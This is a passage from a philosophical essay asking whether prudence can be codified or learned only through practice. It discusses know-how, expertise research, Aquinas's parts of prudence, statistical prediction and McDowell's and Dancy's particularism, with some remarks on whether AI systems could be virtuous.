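The condition about a practical mode deals with a simple counterexample. A swimming teacher points to someone in the pool and truly tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes her and now knows, of a certain way, that it is a way for him to swim, but he still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson would say that he grasps the way only as the one his teacher is pointing to. They compare such a case to that of a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire but does not realise that they are his own. He lacks a way of thinking about the man he sees that would make him act.

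It is hard to explain what it means to grasp a way of swimming practically. If it means being able to swim in that way, the account relies on the ability that Ryle had in mind and adds a proposition to it. If it means something else, it is unclear why it should enable anyone to swim. John Koethe raised the first worry in 2002, and *Practical modes of presentation* (Glick 2015) argues that practical modes cannot solve the problem. Stanley also tried to do without them, by requiring knowledge of how one could swim in one's present physical state. In Glick's counterexample, a skilled swimmer named Mary forgets how she swims, although her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she is able to swim now, but she would still sink.

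Carlotta Pavese proposes to explain the practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a system can already execute. Someone who represents swimming this way can therefore swim, which the pupil can't. This removes some of the mystery, but the operations belong to a particular swimmer, and a printed copy of the program would not help a reader who lacked them. The proposal also makes it harder to argue that programs are limited because skill is practical, since Pavese uses a program as her model of what makes knowledge practical.

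### Knowing that this is the moment

In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) describe a skill as a disposition to acquire knowledge suited to the action as the situation unfolds. A good conversationalist comes to know at one point that she should speak, and at another that she should stop. They also cite evidence from cricket, where the ball may travel at 160 kilometres an hour. Good batsmen use the motion of the bowler's arm before he releases the ball, and researchers find differences in this ability between novices and skilled players, and between skilled and elite players. Stanley and Williamson count what the batsman picks up from this motion as knowledge.

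This account can also explain why people acquire skills gradually. Ryle thought that a person learns a truth at a particular moment but improves at a skill over time. A disposition to acquire knowledge can also improve, by producing more or better knowledge, or producing it faster.

At the dinner, then, the host knows that she should change the subject now, which is a proposition, true or false like any other. But she could not have written it down usefully the day before, and a note saying "now" would not help the next host. Stanley and Williamson accept this, and hold that such knowledge cannot be explained without words like "now" and "this". They imagine a neuroscientist, paralysed from birth, who has learned every proposition in the books of a perfected neuroscience. After an operation he learns to ride a bicycle, and on their view he either grasps new propositions or grasps old ones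 in a radically new way. So even the leading defenders of the propositional view think that a cyclist knows something he could not have learned from reading alone.

This makes step 4 less important than it looks. Even if step 4 is false and the host's knowledge is propositional, that knowledge could still be uncodifiable. But the word "now" doesn't prove that it is. All the right moments may share some feature that nobody has yet described, and if they do, a general principle would pick them out.

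Other philosophers reject the propositional view because of evidence from amnesia. A patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery for epilepsy, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. This suggests that the brain stores skills separately from facts. Stanley and Pavese reply that HM could do the task only after someone had reminded him what it was, so he also relied on factual knowledge. In any event, the case is a poor model for prudence, since Aquinas counted memory among the parts of prudence. A host who forgot each evening which friend had lent money to the other would soon stop being good at keeping the peace.

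Other philosophers take intermediate positions. John Bengson and Marc Moffett hold that knowing how to do something involves knowing a way of doing it, much as one knows a city, and having a correct conception of that way. Yuri Cath argues for a practical kind of propositional knowledge that tolerates more luck than the ordinary kind. In his example, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from correct instructions in a book that its disgruntled author otherwise filled with mistakes. Cath thinks Charlie knows how to change the bulb, although many philosophers would deny that such a lucky true belief is knowledge.

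Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, finds that a theory of know-how must meet two demands that are hard to reconcile, one from skill and one from rationality. Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, tries to meet both by building on John McDowell, who holds a similar view of virtue. For Nagase, a capacity is rational if its owner can improve it by using connections among the features of a situation. A chess player sees that a certain square would be right for the knight if the queen were not attacking it, and learns from such connections. She needs critical reflection to acquire and maintain the skill, but not each time she uses it, and she need not be able to state what she does in general propositions. This seems to describe the host too. Nagase says only that the player's kind of sensitivity may go beyond any general rule, which is weaker than step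 5.

### From novice to expert

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made a stronger claim in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages in learning a skill such as driving. The novice follows rules about things he can recognise without experience, such as changing gear at a given speed. The advanced beginner also uses cues that nobody has defined for him, such as the sound of the engine. There are soon too many cues to attend to, so the competent driver chooses a plan and attends only to what matters for it, and he feels responsible for the result. The proficient driver sees at once that he is entering a bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. The expert takes his foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

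The brothers later applied the scheme to ethics. A child learns never to lie, then learns some exceptions, and, if all goes well, becomes an adult who tells the truth or withholds it as the situation requires, without applying any rule. Hubert Dreyfus compared rules to training wheels. He saw no more reason to think that an expert's rules have become unconscious than to think that training wheels a child no longer needs are still on the bicycle but invisible.

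Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus reported an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is decent evidence that he was not consciously reasoning his way to each move. But the experiment tested only one player, and the addition would not have stopped his brain from carrying out a procedure he was unaware of.

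Stanley and Williamson object that Dreyfus moves too quickly from the premise that general rules do not guide skilled action to the conclusion that reasons don't guide it either. Even if the host has no rule, she has a reason to change the subject, which is that these two guests are about to quarrel.

Experts also deliberate. Chess masters spend many minutes on a difficult move when the clock allows it, and the philosopher Barbara Montero has argued that deliberation has a place even in bodily skills. The Dreyfus brothers accepted that experts stop to think when there is time and much depends on the result, but thought they then test an intuition rather than derive an answer from principles. This may be right about chess, but in ethics other people can also demand reasons. Someone who refuses to return a friend's sword owes him an explanation, whereas a cyclist doesn't have to explain to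 anyone how she stayed upright.

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill that its owner can explain. An apprentice electrician has to learn why the wires run where they do, because if he only copies his teacher's wiring, he will go wrong in a house with a different layout. The idea comes from Plato, who distinguished a craft, whose practitioner can explain what he does, from a knack. By that standard, the Dreyfus brothers' expert might have only a knack.

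Annas seems right about learning, since reasons help a learner deal with new cases. It is less clear that everyone who has a virtue can explain it. The host who says only that she could tell is no worse at preventing quarrels. Perhaps she could say more, for instance that one guest had put down his fork and another had gone quiet. But those remarks don't amount to a rule, since on another evening a guest may put down his fork because he has finished eating. One can therefore agree with Annas that a virtuous person gives reasons and still doubt that anyone could codify them.

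Explanations can also be sincere and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on ball players whose eyes jump ahead of the ball at least once during its flight, though the players believe they are tracking it all the way. If the host is similarly mistaken, someone who interviewed her to write a rule would record the wrong signs. Annas could answer that a virtuous person's explanation should show why the action was right and need not describe what went on in her head. This defends Annas's view of virtue well, but it does little to help a programmer who hopes to copy the process.

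### Skills that nobody can state and machines can reproduce

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi discussed cycling in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Most cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance. Roughly, they steer towards the side on which they are falling, and the curve pushes them upright again. In a simplified model, a rider leaning at an angle *θ* stays balanced on a curve of radius *r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At the same lean, halving the speed reduces the radius to a quarter, so a slow rider has to turn much more sharply. Polanyi pointed out that nobody could steer by this formula while riding, and that it leaves out other things that matter.

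Machines can closely imitate some skills that people cannot fully put into words. In 2011, the Japanese robot builder Masahiko Yamaguchi demonstrated a small robot that rides a bicycle by measuring its own lean and turning the handlebars. Its program consists of explicit instructions that no cyclist could have dictated. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a program learn to balance a simulated bicycle by trial and error. They penalised it when the bicycle fell and gave it no rule for steering. People also recognise a friend's face at a glance but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick her out of a crowd. Engineers have trained programs on photographs to recognise faces without writing such a description.

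So a machine may be able to reproduce a skill that the person who has it cannot state, either by following rules that someone else worked out or by learning. Prudence may still be out of reach for other reasons. Everybody can see when a bicycle has fallen over, and mechanics explains why, but we have no comparable test of whether the host was right to interrupt, and no comparable theory of friendship. These are serious reasons to doubt that a program would match her, but they would be just as serious if everything she knew were propositional, because they concern how to check the program's verdicts and what theory to build it on.

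Ryle could have accepted the robot example and still denied that the robot knows how to ride. He says that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but people don't call either of them intelligent. He reserves the word for those who apply standards to their own performance, by correcting lapses and learning from examples. It is debatable whether a program that adjusts itself after each fall does this. But that question is about whether the program possesses a skill, and a machine can produce correct results without possessing one.

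If every propositional account of skill fails, a prudent person cannot write down all that she knows, and a programmer who relies on her testimony will have an incomplete set of rules. This gap would not limit a programmer who works by other means, so steps 5 and 6 still need separate arguments.

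## What practice teaches and how reliably

People who can't explain how they judge well must still have learned it somehow, and according to step 3 they learned it only through practice in real life. Aristotle supports this view in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he remarks that young people can be good at geometry but not prudent, because getting to know particulars takes time.

He then asks why a boy can't become a physicist either. He suggests that the objects of mathematics are abstractions, whereas the first principles of physics come from experience, and that young people repeat these principles without conviction. This comparison gives step 3 little support, because a subject can depend on experience without each learner having to supply it. Physicists have written down much of what experience taught them, and a student today can learn most of it without repeating their experiments.

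The chicken example, earlier in Book 6, has the same weakness. One person knows that light meat is healthy but doesn't know which meats are light. Another knows that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thinks the second is more likely to produce health, because action is about particulars and the first person doesn't know what to cook. This explains rather well why people with experience often do better than people with theory. But "chicken is healthy" is still a general statement, and a cook could read it in a book. To find out whether the chicken in front of her has gone off, she has to smell it. Aristotle has this kind of knowledge in mind too, since he compares grasping a particular case to seeing that a figure is a triangle.

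In Book 1 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives a different reason for doubting the young. He says immaturity comes from living by one's feelings, not from age, and that people who live this way don't benefit from knowing how to live. On this account, many years of practice may not be enough, because a person can still live by their feelings at sixty.

### The eight parts of prudence

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to tell her 84-year-old father to stop driving. In *The Summa Theologica*, Aquinas lists eight things she would need for a prudent decision: memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness, reason, foresight, circumspection and caution. *Treatise on Prudence* compares them to the walls, roof and foundation of a building, because a complete act of prudence requires them all.

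Aquinas counts memory as a part of prudence because prudent people go by what happens in most cases, and they learn this by remembering many cases. Other people's records can supply much of this. The daughter has only her own father to go by, but his doctor has seen hundreds of elderly drivers and his insurer has files on thousands. Love (2019), in *Aquinas's 'Integral Parts of Prudence' as a Resource for Human Formation*, points out that memory is the only part for which Aquinas offers practical methods of training. Two of them, putting things in order and going over them often, would suit any body of knowledge.

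Reason here means skill in applying general principles to varied and uncertain cases. A teacher can explain good reasoning, but pupils usually need exercises too. Foresight, which Aquinas considers the chief part of prudence, directs present means to a future end. The daughter can use records to estimate how likely her father is to have an accident, but she can't learn from them what she is trying to achieve. Caution guards against evils that accompany good things or look like them. Aquinas says reason can grasp the evils that happen often, and people can list those. He thinks the rare ones are infinite in number and beyond reason's grasp, so neither a list nor a lifetime of practice would prepare her for all of them.

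Understanding, shrewdness and circumspection are harder to get from someone else. Aquinas uses "understanding" to mean a correct estimate of some particular end, which he describes as a kind of inner perception. The daughter might see that her father cares much less about the car than about visiting his brother on Sundays. Shrewdness is the ability to find the answer for oneself, sometimes with no time to ask anyone, so another person can't supply it. Circumspection is checking whether the circumstances spoil a means that is good in itself. In Aquinas's example, signs of affection usually win affection, but they fail with someone who suspects flattery. Similarly, the daughter's offer to drive her father everywhere might fail if he took it as an insult.

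Aquinas answers the objection that circumstances are infinite by saying that only a few of them change the judgement. A wise stranger could therefore advise the daughter by telephone if she told him those few. But she would have to know which ones to mention, and she probably learned that by dealing with people, especially her father.

Docility, a readiness to learn from others, is hard to reconcile with the word "only" in step 3. Aquinas argues that practical matters vary endlessly, so no one person can consider them all, certainly not in a short time. People therefore need teaching, especially from the old. He repeats Aristotle's advice to attend to the unproved opinions of experienced and prudent people as much as to their proofs, and he thinks that even the learned need docility, since nobody is self-sufficient in matters of prudence. In the same question he says that prudence is perfected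 "through practice or grace", so even apart from teaching, he doesn't treat practice as the only route.

An unproved opinion, like each of the judge's ten thousand recorded decisions about deposits, is a verdict without the reasoning behind it. Aquinas therefore recommends to human learners something close to the material an engineer would use to train a program. A docile pupil has advantages over a program that only receives the records. He can choose whom to trust, describe his own problem and ask what the old man meant. He also has some experience to connect the advice with, and without it he might only repeat the words, like Aristotle's young student of physics. These advantages show that testimony works better alongside practice, but not that practice alone teaches prudence.

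### What practice supplies

Practice could improve judgement by giving people a stock of cases, training them to notice what matters, showing them how their decisions turned out, or changing what they want and feel. The cases are the easiest of these to pass on, judging by the insurer's files.

One study suggests that people can sometimes also teach others to notice what matters, although this skill looks more personal. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents and identified a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After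 confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, researchers wrote a course to teach the signs to newcomers.

Many hospitals adopted the course, although that isn't evidence that its students became as good as the original nurses. Still, the case shows that some people's practice can become instruction for others, even when those who practised couldn't have written it themselves. This was easier because infection is a definite condition that a blood test can confirm, whereas no such test can confirm that the daughter spoke to her father at the right moment.

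People learn from repetition only when they get feedback, and whether moral life provides enough of it is an empirical question. Prudence also depends on desire and emotion. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that educators steer the young by pleasure and pain, and that enjoying and hating the right things matters most in forming a virtuous character. A son who speaks lovingly to his father only to stay in the will is not prudent, even though he does the right thing, and the same is true of the swindler who returns small deposits.

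Emotion also affects what people learn from feedback. Someone who lies to a friend, gets away with it and feels no shame will learn that lying works. Trained desire therefore also matters for reaching the same verdicts as a prudent person, at least when learners have to judge their own choices. A parent can judge a child's choices, and an engineer can judge a machine's, so the learner doesn't always need the right feelings at the start.

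### Behaving virtuously and being virtuous

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, deny that AI systems can be virtuous because virtue, in their view, requires doing the right actions, with the right feelings, in the right way. They think AI has no feelings, which would be enough to support their conclusion, but they set feelings aside because supporters of moral machines would object that requiring them is too demanding.

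Constantinescu and Crisp imagine a child in the path of a vehicle, who might be pushed clear by a bystander, a rolling stone or a robot. They allow that a robot that has learned to pursue a general goal, such as protecting children, acts more like the bystander, who means to save the child, than like the stone. But they distinguish doing what virtue requires from doing it virtuously. Aristotle says that to act virtuously, a person must know what he is doing, choose the action for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. Constantinescu and Crisp concede that AI may arguably meet the first two conditions now or soon, but they deny that it can meet the third, because character shows itself only over a whole life.

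This is a surprising place to draw the line, because a trained system whose parameters no longer change has a steadier disposition than most people do, while choosing an action for its own sake seems much harder for a machine. Constantinescu and Crisp probably mean more by character than steadiness. They say that a good person's reasons are part of how he sees the situation, so he doesn't have to work out each time whether he has a reason to help. They also contrast ethical deliberation, which considers particular people in particular contexts, with an AI system's mathematical calculation. But if calculation left out the context, the system would sometimes do the wrong thing, and so would not even behave virtuously.

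In *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, Schuurman (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from his view that moral responsibility requires control over one's actions and awareness of them. He denies that a trained network has control because its internal numbers, once fixed by training, determine its output for any input. But if physical causes determine human decisions, the same reasoning would rule out human virtue, and many philosophers think people can still control choices that are physically determined. Schuurman also claims that an AI system has no more awareness than a spreadsheet. This claim avoids the objection, but he gives little argument for it.

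Schuurman uses the term "virtue-by-proxy" for good behaviour that a machine gets from virtuous people, whether its programmers or the people who rated its answers during training. He expects the results to be very limited. He finds it hard to imagine software that even approximates courage, and he thinks a computer can at best approximate virtuous behaviour if virtue includes factors that are hard to quantify. Most people only approximate it too, so this last point doesn't by itself put machines below them. His idea helps assess step 3 because it separates the person who practised from the system that gives the verdict. If the raters became prudent through practice, the system might benefit from that practice without having had any of its own.

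Tabaczek denies machines properly human virtues on Thomist grounds. He accepts that virtue develops through repeated actions, which a machine could also perform, but he objects that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to have these virtues. On Aquinas's view, intellect and will belong to an immaterial soul, and prudence directs a person towards natural goods and ultimately towards the vision of God. A machine is an assembly of parts whose goals come from its engineers. Tabaczek would still allow the term "machine prudence", for instance for a medical system that uses data about a patient's past and present condition to judge which treatment would suit him.

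This argument will persuade people who accept Aquinas's account of the soul, and probably few others. It also makes practice almost irrelevant to whether a machine can have prudence. If a machine lacks prudence because it has no soul, no amount of experience would make it prudent, though it could still give excellent advice about the old man's driving.

### When experience can be trusted

Researchers can test whether practice improves people's verdicts, at least in the professions. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions were good. They expected to disagree in their joint article but came to agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are reliable signs of what is happening or will happen. The expert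 must also have had the opportunity to learn these cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

Firefighting meets the conditions fairly well. There are usually early signs that a building will collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Klein and his colleagues found that experienced commanders usually thought of just one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. According to Kahneman and Klein, these commanders drew on years of thinking and talking about firefighting as well as on the fires they had fought.

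In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence and found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and court judges. Respect and long service may therefore not indicate skill, which is a problem for anyone who would learn prudence from a respected judge's decisions. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think this mixed pattern is normal.

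An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. The best play in poker often loses, but good players win over time and can learn from that. Misleading feedback is a worse problem. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

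In moral life, too, long practice can make a person more confident without improving his judgement. A manager who decides that a new employee is dishonest may watch him closely and tell him nothing. The employee becomes secretive in response, and the manager takes this as proof that he is a good judge of people. A man who flatters his friends sees them smile each time and concludes that he is kind.

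Some parts of moral life seem to meet the conditions. Most people can hear tension in a familiar voice, and someone who makes a tactless joke at dinner often finds out within seconds. People get thousands of chances to learn how to apologise or when to leave someone alone. But the daughter will probably tell a parent to stop driving only once or twice in her life. If she speaks and her father becomes depressed, she won't know whether he would have had an accident otherwise. If she says nothing and he drives safely for another year, she may have been right or merely lucky. Decisions like this, for which people most want a wise adviser, don't clearly meet either condition.

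People also cannot easily judge by introspection how good their judgement is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he understood each one. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood the candidates. Before following Aristotle's advice to trust experienced people, one should therefore ask what they had experience of and whether they would have found out when they were wrong.

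### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes ranging from success at college to violent behaviour. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

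One reason is that people are inconsistent. They often judge the same case differently on different days, whereas a formula gives the same answer every time. Lewis Goldberg showed the effect of this inconsistency in a 1970 study. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether each of 861 patients, whose diagnoses had been settled independently, was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he estimated the weights on the test's 11 scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the resulting formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

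A formula that copies a clinician's usual way of weighing the scales can diagnose more accurately than he does, because it applies his weights consistently. Suppose the formula's scores correlate at 0.5 with the true diagnosis, and his actual judgements correlate at only 0.8 with those scores because he is inconsistent. If the inconsistency is unrelated to the diagnosis, his judgements correlate with the diagnosis at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The formula would do worse if his departures from his usual weighting reflected insight into unusual patients, but Goldberg's result suggests that they were mostly noise.

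Robyn Dawes went further in 1979 and argued that the exact weights matter little. Formulas that put every cue on the same scale and add them up with equal weights also tend to predict better than experts. Choosing the cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction still takes human judgement, but a person can do this once for thousands of cases.

William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better than human experts in 63 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate, a modest advantage. But if experience gave people a kind of judgement that no formula could equal, experts should have done better in far more than 8 of the studies.

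Kahneman and Klein reject the inference that experts are incompetent. In most of the tasks in these studies, all the cues were weak, and the formulas were often wrong too. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find the cues when they are strong and feedback is quick. The studies therefore give little reason to doubt the fire commander's skill, but they do give reason to doubt someone who claims special insight into who will reoffend.

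### Deciding which outcomes matter

Defenders of step 3 can reply that all these studies test predictions of outcomes the researchers had already chosen, such as whether a patient was psychotic or a student passed, while prudence also requires deciding which outcomes matter. Suppose a good formula puts the father's risk of a serious accident in the next year at 3 per cent. Somebody still has to decide whether that is too high, given the danger to other people on the road and what Sundays with his brother mean to him. Kahneman and Klein support part of this reply, since their conditions for building a useful algorithm include a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and confidence that one has listed the right variables.

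The reply is good, but it concedes a lot. If foresight is the chief part of prudence, as Aquinas thought, then much of prudence is judging what will probably happen. A prudent daughter would want to know about the formula, and if she had guessed 1 per cent from a few trips in the passenger seat, she should probably revise her guess. Refusing to look at the figures because she has known her father all her life would be a failure of docility.

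It is also a problem for step 3. If there is no agreed sign that a decision was right, it is hard to see what corrects people as they practise. The defender can point to other people's reactions and to one's own regret. The father may thank his daughter two years later, or her brother may tell her that she humiliated him. Such feedback is slow and sometimes mistaken, but people do seem to become more considerate by receiving it. But much of it is in words, which other people can record. Regret is harder to record, and so is the look on the father's face, which may have taught her more than anything he said.

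So step 3 is too strong as stated. Most people probably do need practice to become prudent, especially to learn to notice what matters in a case nobody has described to them. But they also need teaching, and practice without honest correction can make them worse. Step 3 is most plausible as a claim about possessing prudence, because a person's desires change mainly through what she does and how she feels about it afterwards. For matching a prudent person's verdicts, the evidence supports only the claim that somebody must have practised under good conditions before there are verdicts worth recording. It doesn't follow that every person or machine that learns from those verdicts needs the same practice.

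## Whether right action can be stated in a finite set of principles

Step 5, the claim that no set of explicit rules captures prudence, would be hard to defend if someone found a finite set of principles that gave the right verdict in every case. John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives the best-known argument that nobody will find one.

### McDowell's argument

In McDowell's example, a kind person does what kindness requires because the situation requires it, so she must be aware of the requirement. She need not have the word "kind" in mind, as long as she sees the action as the thing to do. McDowell calls this awareness a sensitivity and compares it to perception. He identifies the virtue with the sensitivity, because an action that needed a further incentive, such as a good reputation, would not show kindness.

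McDowell also assumes that a virtue produces only right actions. Sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong, because another person has a right that matters more. A kind person has to recognise these cases, so she also needs the sensitivity that belongs to fairness. McDowell extends the point to all the virtues and concludes that they are really one complex sensitivity to what situations require.

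McDowell thinks that even if virtue is a kind of knowledge, no adult moral outlook could be stated as a general premise about how to behave. Such a premise, combined with one about the particular situation, would let us deduce what the virtuous person would decide. However subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike its own author as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind since writing it.

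One of his examples is a person who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Suppose she writes down the rule "comfort a friend in trouble, even if it means missing a party". The next party is her sister's wedding, and the friend has failed a driving test, so she adds an exception for weddings. Then, on the morning of another wedding, a friend tells her that he is thinking of killing himself. Each time, she decides that the rule is mistaken and trusts her judgement of the case instead.

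McDowell thinks people resist this conclusion because of a prejudice that a person can go on doing the same thing from case to case only if some formula guides her. If nobody can state the formula, her decisions about friends and weddings look arbitrary to them. He tries to remove the prejudice with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008.

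The pupil's numbers up to 1000 fit the formula 2*n*, where *n* is the position in the series. They fit equally well a formula that gives 2*n* up to the 500th number and 4*n* − 1000 after it. Nothing he wrote before 1004 shows which formula he was following. If he says "I'm adding 2 each time", we can ask the same question about what he means by those words. McDowell thinks we are right to expect 1002, but that our confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not on a formula running mechanically in the pupil's mind. Even arithmetic therefore depends on shared responses, so moral judgement's more obvious dependence on them is no reason to call it arbitrary.

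### How well the steps hold up

Comparing moral judgment to perception does little to show that morality can't be codified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the reply that a fluent speaker can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if rules govern grammar. Similarly, a kind person might respond to a pattern that she can't describe but someone else could.

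The claim that every code will fail is a reasonable prediction, since people keep finding exceptions to the moral rules they write, but the weddings show only that her first two drafts failed. McDowell cites Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, which is close to the conclusion he wants to support.

McDowell's prediction also depends on trusting the verdict about the case more than the code. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, which is a complete code in one sentence. Some of its implications strike most people as wrong, and many utilitarians reply that most people are mistaken. He suggests in a footnote that people believe something like utilitarianism must be right partly because they assume there must be a decision procedure. That may be true of some utilitarians, but it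 doesn't show that their principle is false.

Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, objects that the word "mechanical" caricatures the opposing view. Someone following a Kantian principle of helpfulness, for example, still needs judgement and imagination to work out what would help a particular person in a particular culture. A principle that people apply with judgement could therefore work in cases where a principle applied mechanically fails. This is a good defence of moral principles, but it doesn't help a programmer who wants instructions that a machine can follow without judgement.

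Wittgenstein's "add 2" example counters the argument that moral judgement must have a formula because it would otherwise be inconsistent, but it gives no reason to think that moral judgement lacks one. "Add 2" is about as codifiable as anything could be, and a pocket calculator can continue the series indefinitely. So even if understanding always depends on shared responses, that dependence is compatible with having a formula. McDowell accepts this about arithmetic, and he says there are no hard cases in mathematics.

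One can also question McDowell's assumption that a virtue produces only right actions. Suppose "kindness" means only a settled concern for other people's feelings, which can conflict with fairness. Then a finite principle might state what kindness asks for, such as "the fact that an action would comfort someone counts in its favour". McDowell's definition makes kindness very hard to codify, because nobody could state what kindness requires without first settling every possible conflict between it and the other virtues. The weaker definition avoids that problem but leaves the conflicts unsettled, so someone who has principles for kindness and for fairness still has to decide between the friend and the wedding.

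### Features that change sides

Particularists deny that sound moral judgement depends on a supply of true general principles. Jonathan Dancy, particularism's most prominent defender, bases this on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that favours an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates holism with funny remarks. At a dull dinner, the fact that a remark would be funny is a reason to make it. But if the remark mocks a guest who has just lost his job, its humour makes things worse, because the others will laugh and repeat it, whereas they would soon forget a feeble joke. The humour is then a reason against making the remark, rather than a reason for it that is outweighed. The invented scores below show this pattern, with higher scores meaning a stronger case for making the remark.

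| | Not funny | Funny |
|---|---|---|
| Mocks nobody present | 0 | 1 |
| Mocks someone present | −1 | −2 |

Being funny raises the score in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row. But a short formula generates the whole table. Let *f* be 1 if the remark is funny and 0 if not, and let *m* be 1 if it mocks someone present and 0 if not. The score is *f* − *m* − 2*fm*. The last term makes humour lower the score when the remark mocks someone present, and a program could easily calculate it.

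Holism does not refute principles, mainly because a principle can list the conditions under which a feature counts. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make this point, and an example of such a principle is "that a remark is funny counts for making it if it mocks nobody present, and against it if it does". They also note that Kant, who firmly believed in moral principles, seems to have been a holist about happiness. He thought that the prospect of making someone happy counts for an action only when the action is consistent with the moral law.

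Dancy replies that holism would make such principles "cosmic accidents", since nothing about the way reasons work would lead us to expect them. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness simply were pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasure counts only when it is free of malice. Mark Schroeder, in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010), complains that particularists stress holism without explaining it, and he explains it himself from a few simple assumptions. If something like his explanation is right, whether a feature counts for or against an action varies in a regular way that somebody might be able to state.

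Some features of an action seem always to count the same way, for or against it. Chappell, in *Virtues and rules*, finds it implausible that an action's being the torture of a baby could ever count in its favour. Berker (2007) reports in *Particular Reasons* that Dancy himself has conceded that there may be a "privileged few" reasons that never vary, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain.

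Berker argues that particularists need a second claim, about how reasons combine. Dancy says they don't necessarily combine by simple addition, but this is too weak to rule out principles. Berker gives the example of a rule for two whole numbers, "add them if both are even, and otherwise multiply them." The result is not always a sum, yet the rule fits in one sentence. Particularists have to claim that no finite formula takes us from the reasons in a case to the verdict.

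Berker thinks that this stronger claim, together with holism, makes it unclear what a reason is. We understand what it means for a feature to count in favour of an action partly because such features usually count that way or push the verdict in a regular direction. If neither is true, he argues, "counts in favour" is an empty metaphor. This is a serious problem for Dancy. It is less serious for McDowell, who doesn't think that the virtuous person weighs reasons. He holds that when courage requires someone to stay, the danger is silenced, meaning that she doesn't see it as any reason to run away. Berker himself suggests that particularists might do better without the language of weighing.

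### Counting what a code would need

The dispute over how reasons combine is partly about how long a code would have to be. Suppose, for simplicity, that 20 yes-or-no questions cover everything that bears on whether to break a promise. They might include whether someone extracted the promise by threats, whether breaking it would save a life, and whether the other person has already forgotten it. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of case.

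The simplest code gives each feature a weight and recommends breaking the promise if the weights of the features present add up to more than some threshold. With 20 features, it needs 21 numbers, including the threshold, to cover more than a million kinds of case.

Even under this simple code, a verdict can change repeatedly as we learn more facts. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn that an action breaks a promise and judge it wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. If the broken promise has a weight of −1, the life saved +5 and the greater loss of life −20, the total goes from −1 to +4 to −16. With a threshold of 0, the verdict changes twice, though the weights stay the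 same.

A plain weighted sum cannot represent the funny remark, because there the effect of one feature depends on another. The code needs an extra number for that pair of features. Twenty features form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so allowing for every pairwise interaction takes 190 more numbers, or 211 in all. Three features might also interact in a way that their pairs don't explain, which adds another 1,140. If the code allows for interactions among any number of features, it needs 1,048,576 numbers, one for each kind of case, and is no shorter than a table that lists a verdict for each.

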